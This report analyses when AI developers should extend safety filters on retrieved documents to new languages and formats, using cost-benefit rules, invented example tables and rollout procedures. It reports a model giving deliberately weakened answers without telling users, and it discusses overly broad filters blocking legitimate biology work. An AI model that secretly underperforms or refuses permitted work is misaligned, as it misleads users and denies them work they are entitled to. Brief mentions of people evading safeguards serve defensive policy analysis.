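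The earlier English study also found that a filter did much better when it had the request as well as the page. When given only the pages, Llama Guard 3, an older open classifier, flagged 39.4% of those that directly assisted the behaviour and 18.8% of those that argued against it. When given the request and page together, it flagged 86.1% of harmful pairs and none of 488 harmless ones. By the 3/*n* rule, its false positive rate on such pairs is probably below about 0.6%.

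Its recall fell to 35.0% when Nawal and colleagues replaced the harmful requests with a neutral instruction to summarise the same pages. If the request reveals a harmful purpose in a share *q* of hazardous retrievals, the combined check catches about

recall = 86.1% × *q* + 35.0% × (1 − *q*)

That is 61% when *q* is 50%, and 40% when *q* is 10%. Hazardous pages that turn up in an ordinary literature search would have a low *q*, because nothing in the request suggests harm. Better request screening does little for those cases, so a developer worried about them needs a document filter that works without signs of harm in the request.

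Answer screening also affects the choice. When Nawal and colleagues translated only the page, 83% to 98% of answers stayed in English, depending on the group of models. An English answer filter would therefore still be useful when an English-speaking user's assistant opens a page in another language, which lowers *g*. The filter would give less protection to users who write in other languages, unless it also covered those languages.

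In the earlier study, Llama Guard 3 also screened answers. Harmful answers still got through in 5.1% of cases, compared with 47.1% in the main experiment without the filter. If the two figures cover the same models and requests, *g* was about 11%. The filter's false positive rate was 21% to 25%, so a developer who could not accept that many false flags would have a higher *g*.

### Closing one gap while others stay open

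Critics of partial coverage argue that closing one gap achieves little while a person can use another source, an ordinary search engine or another company's model. Marshall and colleagues designed their tests partly to compare access to sensitive biology across the range of models. In July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro still did not refuse about a quarter of their hazardous prompts. When a developer covers one more language in its own assistant, it does not change what other products will answer.

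Supporters reply that closing each gap in coverage makes the remaining material harder to find, and some people will give up. It also reduces casual exposure, in which people get hazardous material without looking for it. These people have no reason to look for a substitute, but most of them also have no wish to cause harm, so preventing casual exposure may block many documents while removing little risk.

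The two arguments imply different patterns as a developer closes more gaps, which the table compares using invented numbers. The substitution column assumes five open sources, each with an independent 30% chance of containing a given item. The effort column assumes that each closure adds 10 hours of work and that the time people are willing to spend is exponentially distributed with a mean of 50 hours.

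| Gap closed | Fall in the chance that the item is available | Fall in attempts, as a share of the original number |
|---|---:|---:|
| First | 7 points | 18% |
| Second | 10 points | 15% |
| Third | 15 points | 12% |
| Fourth | 21 points | 10% |
| Fifth | 30 points | 8% |

Closing the first gap removes the least risk if substitution dominates, so a developer should then judge related gaps as a group. If effort dominates, the first closure removes the most risk, and even partial coverage helps immediately. The effect is much smaller on determined people. If they were willing to spend an average of 500 hours instead of 50, closing the first gap would deter only 2% of them.

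Evidence from website blocking in the United Kingdom is mixed. In *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2020) studied three rounds of court-ordered blocks on sites offering pirated films and television. Blocking the most popular site in 2012 did not increase the use of legal services, and its users turned to other piracy sites. Blocking 19 sites in 2013 and 53 in 2014 reduced piracy and raised affected users' visits to paid legal services by 7% to 12%. None of the blocks removed films from the internet, so the researchers attribute the difference to the effort of finding and learning to use another site. In an earlier version of the paper, Danaher, Smith and Telang (2015) disclosed that their research programme received gifts from the film industry's trade association, which had no editorial control.

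Partial controls on search engines may also have had a large effect. The Independent reports on a study that found a 67% fall in searches for child sexual exploitation material after Google and Microsoft began blocking them in 2013. Chad Steel, who wrote the study, warned that people were still using unfiltered search engines elsewhere. The fall in searches may therefore overstate the fall in access.

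Neither case is a close match. Film viewers could switch to a similar legal service, but someone who wants to make a weapon has no legal equivalent. Film viewers also had to look for new sites themselves, whereas an assistant that is blocked from one document can open the next search result within seconds, so the user may not notice any extra effort. The substitution argument is therefore stronger for common material, which an assistant can easily find elsewhere. If a method is described in only one or two places, closing a single gap may be enough to stop the assistant from helping.

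### Evidence that would decide between the arguments

Developers can test much of this with harmless tasks. They could ask people to use an assistant to find obscure but safe technical information, while withholding none, some or all of the relevant languages and formats in random order. If success barely falls until the last sources are withheld, people are mostly substituting the sources that remain. If the time needed rises as soon as the first sources are withheld, that supports the effort argument. Clymer and colleagues propose timing testers in a similar way, though their testers try to evade safeguards. Developers could then use the measured times in the uplift model.

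Timed tests do not show how much extra work would make someone with a harmful aim give up. A developer could extend coverage to a few languages at a time, run a silent filter in the others that flags content without blocking it, and look for clues in the logs. A rise in correct flags in the languages not yet covered would suggest displacement, meaning that people have switched to those languages. A fall would suggest diffusion of benefit, where a safeguard reduces harm beyond the area it covers. CREST's *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures* notes that few evaluations of crime and security measures look for such side effects, so a developer should plan how to measure them before the rollout begins.

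Danaher and colleagues checked whether people who had used the blocked sites heavily changed their behaviour more than light users did. An evaluation of extra filter coverage could similarly compare users who often retrieved documents in the newly covered language with those who rarely did.

Even a large developer may have too few cases to learn much this way. If a language produces 24 correct flags a year, chance could move the count by about ten, enough to hide a shift of a third of the cases. Most flags are also false, so a record of what flagged users did next would mainly show how scientists respond when the filter withholds a paper.

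## Choosing which gaps to close first

Extending a filter to another language or file format stops some hazardous documents but also withholds some harmless ones. To decide whether the extension is worthwhile, a developer has to set *V*, the number of false blocks it would accept to stop one hazardous document. A false block is one harmless document withheld from one user.

### The break-even rule

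The rule uses the base rate *b*, the filter's recall *r* and its false positive rate *f*, all for the new language or format. It also uses *w*, the share of caught documents that would otherwise have helped the user. In the notation from the earlier estimate of the benefit of coverage, *w* = *u* × *m* × *g*.

For each document it screens, the filter averts harm worth *b* × *r* × *w* × *V* on average and causes (1 − *b*) × *f* false blocks. Hazardous documents are so rare that the second figure is almost exactly *f*. Leaving compute aside, wider coverage therefore pays when

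*V* > *f* / (*b* × *r* × *w*)

Suppose 1 in 100,000 documents is hazardous, recall is 80% and *w* is 20%. A million documents then include 10 hazardous ones. The filter catches 8, and 1.6 of those would have got through without the new coverage. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, the filter also withholds 1,000 harmless documents, or 625 for each hazardous document that only the new coverage stops, so the break-even value of *V* is 625. If the false positive rate is 5%, the filter withholds 50,000 harmless documents and the break-even value rises to 31,250.

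Doctors use the same reasoning in decision curve analysis, a method for judging diagnostic tests. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more. At a 20% risk there are four unnecessary biopsies for every cancer found, so he regards a missed cancer as four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. A developer could ask specialists for a similar threshold for papers.

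Their answers will vary widely, because most people who retrieve a hazardous document mean no harm. Suppose one such retrieval in two million would contribute to a catastrophe costing $100 billion. Stopping a document is worth $50,000 on average. If a false block costs a researcher $5 in lost time, *V* is 10,000. Someone who thinks misuse is a hundred times less likely would put *V* at 100, and no one can check either figure against experience. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) recommend a test if it has the highest benefit across a range of preferences. A developer can likewise check whether its ranking of gaps holds across a range of values for *V*.

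### A weak filter with a strict threshold

If *V* is 10,000, a filter with a 5% false positive rate fails the test in the example, but the developer can still raise the threshold. If the scores of hazardous and harmless documents follow bell curves of equal width whose averages are 2.5 standard deviations apart, as in the earlier example of a language that the filter handles less well, the false positive rate is about 5% at 80% recall. Raising the threshold until recall falls to 38% cuts the false positive rate to 0.24% and lowers the break-even value of *V* from about 30,000 to about 3,200. Because *V* is above the new break-even value, the filter now does more good than harm, even though it misses most hazardous documents.

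That result depends on the most extreme scores, where the bell-curve assumption is least reliable. Harmless papers on toxins and pathogens probably cluster there, so the developer should measure the false positive rate at the strict threshold instead of calculating it from the curve.

### How far to trust the inputs

Published tests are often too small for this rule. *BELLS-O* (2026) compares 24 systems that screen user prompts and reports detection, false positives, delay and cost for each, which is most of what a developer needs, but it includes only 300 harmless prompts. By the 3/*n* rule, even a system that flagged none of them could have a false positive rate of up to about 1%. In the example, the break-even value would be 6,250 at a false positive rate of 1% and 625 at 0.1%, and a developer could not tell from this test which value applied.

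Mistakes in the labels usually matter less. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that rechecking its smaller model's errors on English prompts cut the miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1%, because most of the apparent misses were labelling errors. That improvement in recall would lower the break-even value by only about 7%. Of the false positives, 97% were real mistakes by the model.

The base rate of hazardous content can affect which filter to choose as well as whether to use one. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for content moderation, adds up penalties for each model's false alarms and misses at different base rates. Qwen2.5-32B had the lowest total under most conditions, but OLMo-2-7B did when at most 5% of the content was harmful. The hazardous share of retrieved documents is probably thousands of times smaller than that, so a filter that scores best on a benchmark full of harmful prompts may be the wrong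 choice for documents.

Logs can help a developer estimate how much harm a false block does. *RAW* (2026) describes a way to measure how a refusal affects users. The method accounts for each prompt's content and risk score, then checks whether the user is still active at the third turn of the conversation. It concerns refused requests, and it would miss much of the harm to research. A virologist who needs an answer may continue the conversation after the filter blocks a source, and someone with a casual question may leave despite losing little.

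### Adding compute

Compute fits into the rule if the developer expresses it in false blocks. Let *c* be the extra compute cost per document divided by the cost of one false block. The condition becomes

*V* > (*f* + *c*) / (*b* × *r* × *w*)

If screening costs half a cent and a false block costs $5, then *c* is 0.001. Including the cost of compute doubles the break-even value from 625 to 1,250 for the filter with a 0.1% false positive rate, but raises it by only 2% for the filter with a 5% rate. Compute costs therefore matter most when a filter has a low false positive rate or a format is expensive to convert into text.

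### Ranking five gaps

The next two tables apply the rule to five gaps. All the inputs are invented, although the compute costs are close to the earlier estimates. In this example, the developer currently lets material in these gaps through unscreened.

| Gap | Documents per year | Hazardous per million | Recall | *w* | False positive rate | Compute per document |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
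| Widely used language | 20 million | 10 | 80% | 20% | 0.5% | $0.005 |
| Lower-resource language | 1 million | 10 | 60% | 50% | 4% | $0.015 |
| Scanned PDFs | 5 million | 20 | 70% | 30% | 1% | $0.03 |
| Supplementary files | 4 million | 20 | 50% | 50% | 2% | $0.05 |
| Lecture audio | 0.5 million | 4 | 50% | 50% | 1% | $0.30 |

If *V* is 10,000 and a false block costs $5, the gaps rank as follows. Every column after the second is in false blocks per year.

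| Gap | Hazardous documents stopped | Harm averted | False blocks | Compute | Net benefit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Widely used language | 32 | 320,000 | 100,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| Scanned PDFs | 21 | 210,000 | 50,000 | 30,000 | 130,000 |
| Supplementary files | 20 | 200,000 | 80,000 | 40,000 | 80,000 |
| Lower-resource language | 3 | 30,000 | 40,000 | 3,000 | −13,000 |
| Lecture audio | 0.5 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 30,000 | −30,000 |

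The order stays the same whether *V* is 5,000 or 20,000, but the number of gaps worth closing rises from two to four. The lecture audio gap is not worth closing, mainly because transcription is expensive, and even free transcription would only bring it to break-even.

If *w* for the widely used language were 10% instead of 20%, because more of its hazardous material was available in English papers that users can read, the new coverage would stop 16 documents instead of 32. The net benefit would fall to 40,000, and the language would drop from first place to third, behind scans and supplementary files. Since *w* is among the hardest inputs to measure, a developer should test how many sources overlap before committing to this order.

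The ranking also depends on how the developer treats unscreened material. If the developer currently blocks every document in the lower-resource language, adding coverage releases 960,000 harmless documents a year. It also lets through 4 hazardous ones, 2 of which would help a user, and this harm is counted as equal to 20,000 false blocks. After subtracting compute, the net benefit is equivalent to avoiding 937,000 false blocks a year, and the language moves from fourth place to first.

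The table leaves out staff time. If scanned PDFs took three months of specialist work and the widely used language took eight, scans would bring a benefit of about 43,000 per month of work and the language 25,000, so a small team should start with scans. The gaps also overlap, because a scanned paper in a newly covered language needs both extensions, so a developer should recalculate the remaining rows after closing each gap.

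### What to do with a flagged document

So far a flag has meant withholding the whole document. A milder response averts less harm when the flag is right and costs less when it is wrong. If it averts a share *α* of the harm and causes a share *β* of the cost of a false block, the break-even value, leaving compute aside, becomes

*V* > (*β* × *f*) / (*α* × *b* × *r* × *w*)

The table compares five responses for the example filter with a 5% false positive rate. The values of *α* and *β* are invented. The net benefit is measured in false blocks per million documents, with *V* set to 10,000.

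| Response | Harm averted (*α*) | Cost of a false flag (*β*) | Break-even *V* | Net benefit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Withhold the document | 100% | 100% | 31,250 | −34,000 |
| Remove the passage | 90% | 25% | 8,700 | 1,900 |
| Fallback | 60% | 20% | 10,400 | −400 |
| Closer automated review | 90% | 10% | 3,500 | 9,400 |
| Log only | 5% | 1% | 6,250 | 300 |

A gap that is not worth closing if the filter withholds whole documents may be worth closing with a milder response. In the ranking example, removing passages instead of whole papers would turn the lower-resource language's net loss of 13,000 into a net benefit of 14,000. Logging has a low break-even value but provides little benefit at any plausible *V*, because the document still reaches the model.

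#### Removing a passage

Removing text suits a paper whose danger lies in one procedure, as long as the filter can find where the procedure begins and ends. It also helps only if the filter uses the option. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) tested a Gemini 3.1 Pro moderator that could allow, warn about, redact or refuse answers from biology assistants. In 1,664 valid decisions, it allowed 1,643 answers, refused 21, and never warned or redacted. Another 72 calls produced output the system could not read, which would count as missing verdicts in a live filter.

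#### Fallback

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) argues that an answer from the less capable Opus 4.8 is a far better experience than a refusal. Switching to a weaker model works when the danger comes from the stronger model's own ability, but it works less well for retrieved documents, because the weaker model can still translate or copy out a hazardous protocol that someone else has written.

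#### Closer review

The assumption that closer review would cut false blocks by 90% may be optimistic. *SIRF* (2026) describes a commercial risk-control system in which a second model rechecks items flagged by a simpler one. In production, the second model released about 20% of the harmless items the first had flagged and left the original restriction on uncertain cases. If a second check on documents did no better, the break-even value would fall only from 31,250 to 25,000.

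Human review is too expensive for routine flags. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a paper on when moderation systems should pass a decision to a person, considers reviews that cost between 40% and 90% as much as a mistake. If a specialist takes 20 minutes at $30 an hour, a review costs $10, twice the assumed cost of a false block. Checking all 50,000 false flags in the example this way would cost as much as 100,000 false blocks, while automated review at five cents per flag would cost as much as 500.

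#### Logging

A log can reveal behaviour that no single document would. Teran, in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, reports that OpenAI concluded building a biological weapon would take weeks or months of work with an AI system. OpenAI therefore looked for patterns of prolonged misuse and could suspend accounts. Under its three-level biological taxonomy, it blocked weapons-related content immediately and usually gave only general answers about dual-use work. A document filter could follow the same scheme by withholding weapons instructions, removing procedures from dual-use papers and logging the rest.

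#### Telling the user

Whichever response a developer chooses, hiding it makes every false flag more harmful, because users who do not know about a flag cannot complain and the developer may never learn of the error. At launch, Fable 5 had a further restriction on requests about developing frontier language models. Fortune (2026) reports that the model gave deliberately weakened answers to such requests without telling the user, and that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and replaced the hidden restriction with a visible fallback (Willison, 2026).

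### The dispute over starting broad

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a biology filter that it knew was too broad, then narrowed it. That filter covered everything the model reads and writes, but developers also have to choose whether to start broad when they extend a filter to new documents.

Anthropic's best argument is that it had no precise filter ready, and it estimates that waiting for one would have delayed general access by "weeks or months". During that time biologists would still have had no access to Fable, and neither would anyone else. A broad filter is also easy to reverse, while the release of a pathogen may not be. Anthropic adds that a viral attack could spread far beyond its target, and that cheaper DNA synthesis and standard laboratory kits have removed some of the practical barriers to such an attack.

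A wide margin also protects against attempts to evade the filter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company's cybersecurity filters deliberately block requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who finds a small weakness reaches only material in this margin, not the most dangerous content. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* gives a reason to expect such attempts in biology, where Anthropic says that some researchers hid their location and the purpose of their work, and that a single request can look entirely legitimate. But Anthropic acted on a pattern of behaviour, so the case supports logging at least as much as a wide margin.

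An anonymous biologist makes the critics' case in *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, a June 2026 guest post on Cremieux's blog. The biologist argues that all technology is dual-use, so anyone who wants to restrict one technology must show that its balance of benefit and harm is unusually bad. This argument is mainly about government regulation, but the biologist also attacks the filter for blocking even the simplest biology questions.

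The best part of the biologist's case is about the secret biological risk tests that Anthropic partly relies on to justify its restrictions. Because outsiders cannot inspect those tests, the biologist examined one of Anthropic's public biology benchmarks and reports basic errors, such as a question about a human organ whose data came from mouse genes. The biologist also argues that AI abilities grow gradually, leaving time to respond to problems as they appear, and that Chinese models would reduce any restriction to a delay of less than a year. The post's sponsor, Mechanize, sells training environments to AI companies, and the biologist relies on two of its essays.

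SecureBio supports safeguards but estimates that open-weight models are only about four months behind closed ones. It concedes that the strongest safeguards offer little practical security if capable, permissive open models are freely available. In the break-even rule, good substitutes reduce the harm that each block prevents.

Errors in a public benchmark are a reason to check the secret tests, but they do not show that the danger is small. Proof is also hard to obtain when harm is rare. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a regulator would need 915 tests before approving a model if an unsafe model fails 1% of the time, and 92,097 if it fails once in 10,000. This assumes that releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and that the model is initially as likely to be safe as unsafe. Neither side can easily obtain that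 much evidence about rare catastrophes, so whoever bears the burden of proof will usually lose.

Restrictions that Anthropic calls "temporary" can last. The August revision mainly helped people with everyday questions, and five months after launch Anthropic was still directing biomedical researchers to a separate access programme. Outside events can also lead a company to widen a filter that should be narrowed. In June, Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's tests showed that less capable models could find the same software flaws, yet the company trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases and flagged more harmless coding requests. Anthropic later reduced cybersecurity interventions by about 60% per session, so filters do get narrowed, but the company decides when.

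Blocking broadly at first makes more sense when launching a model than when extending a filter, because the alternative at launch may be releasing no model at all. A developer that adds Korean to an existing filter already has a working product and can test the extension silently without delaying anything, so it should have evidence from its own traffic before it starts withholding Korean papers. If people are already exploiting a gap, however, broad blocking with a fixed end date is reasonable.

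### A rollout procedure

Developers of other AI systems have published accounts of cautious rollouts. The examples here involve monitors of agents' output and systems that route requests, not filters on retrieved documents.

#### Silent trial

A silent trial, which flags documents without withholding them, is worth running even for simple rules. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a monitor designed to catch an agent's fabricated output. On the first day, one rule wrongly flagged star ratings that legitimately repeated across about ten sources. The developers fixed it the same day, and the monitor raised no alarms in the following 26 days. A document filter could make a similar mistake with a safety statement that a journal prints in every paper. A silent trial doesn't measure recall, so the developer also needs to add known test documents.

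The developer should write down the criteria for success before looking at the results, because it can be tempting to excuse a near miss afterwards. In *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, one controller missed a 10% limit on interventions against legitimate users because the upper bound on its intervention rate was 10.02%.

#### Limits for each language

The break-even rule gives a maximum false positive rate for each language or format:

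maximum *f* = *b* × *r* × *w* × *V* − *c*

With the first example's inputs (*V* = 10,000 and *c* = 0.001), the maximum is 1.5%. At that rate, about 45% of tasks that use 40 documents in the language would contain a false flag, so the developer may want a stricter limit to protect users. A 10% limit would be far too loose for documents, because 99% of such tasks would contain a false flag.

The limit should apply to each language separately, because an average can hide a language that exceeds it. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which describes an open filter for model answers, reports an average F1 of 83.1 over 17 languages, but also breaks down false positives and misses by language group. Papers close to dangerous subjects need a separate limit for the same reason.

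#### Gradual enforcement

After the trial, the developer can start withholding documents for a small share of users. *From Conventional Multi-Vendor Failover to Adaptive API Routing* (2026) describes a system that chooses between outside service providers. Its operators reviewed the system's silent recommendations, enabled the new routing for one operation in one region, and kept a switch to turn it off. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a company gateway that records every policy change and shows administrators which version is in force. With such a record, a developer can trace a sudden rise in Portuguese false flags to the update that caused it.

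#### Appeals

Each notice should identify the withheld document, give the general reason for the flag, and offer a way to appeal in the user's own language. A stronger automated check can handle the appeal first, and a specialist can decide the cases that remain. If 2% of the 100,000 false blocks in the widely used language led to appeals, and each took a specialist 15 minutes, reviewing them would take 500 hours a year. A successful appeal should correct the stored verdict so that the next reader gets the paper without appealing.

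A filter can make many mistakes and still draw few appeals, because busy researchers may give up. The developer should also check a random sample of flags that nobody appealed. It may need to limit repeated appeals from one account, since someone could use them to learn what the filter misses.

#### Conditions for withdrawal

The developer should decide in advance what would make it withdraw the extension, such as a false positive rate that stays above the limit after an attempted repair, or too few correct flags. In the ranking example, the yearly burden of covering the widely used language, including compute, is equivalent to 120,000 false blocks. To justify that with *V* at 10,000, the filter has to stop at least 12 documents a year that would otherwise have helped a user. Since *w* is 20%, that requires at least 60 correct flags among roughly 100,000.

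Specialists can test the developer's estimates by checking a random sample of 5,000 flags. If the estimates are right, about eight of the flags will be correct. If none are correct, the total number of correct flags is probably below 60, too few to justify the extension. At five minutes per document, the check takes one person about ten weeks, so the developer should plan for it before the rollout.

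Withdrawal can mean returning to a silent trial or choosing a milder response, which lets the developer keep collecting evidence. The approval should also expire after a fixed period, perhaps six months, unless new tests support it. *RAW* found that the overall refusal rate tripled within the period its logs cover, so results from the silent trial may be out of date well before the approval expires.
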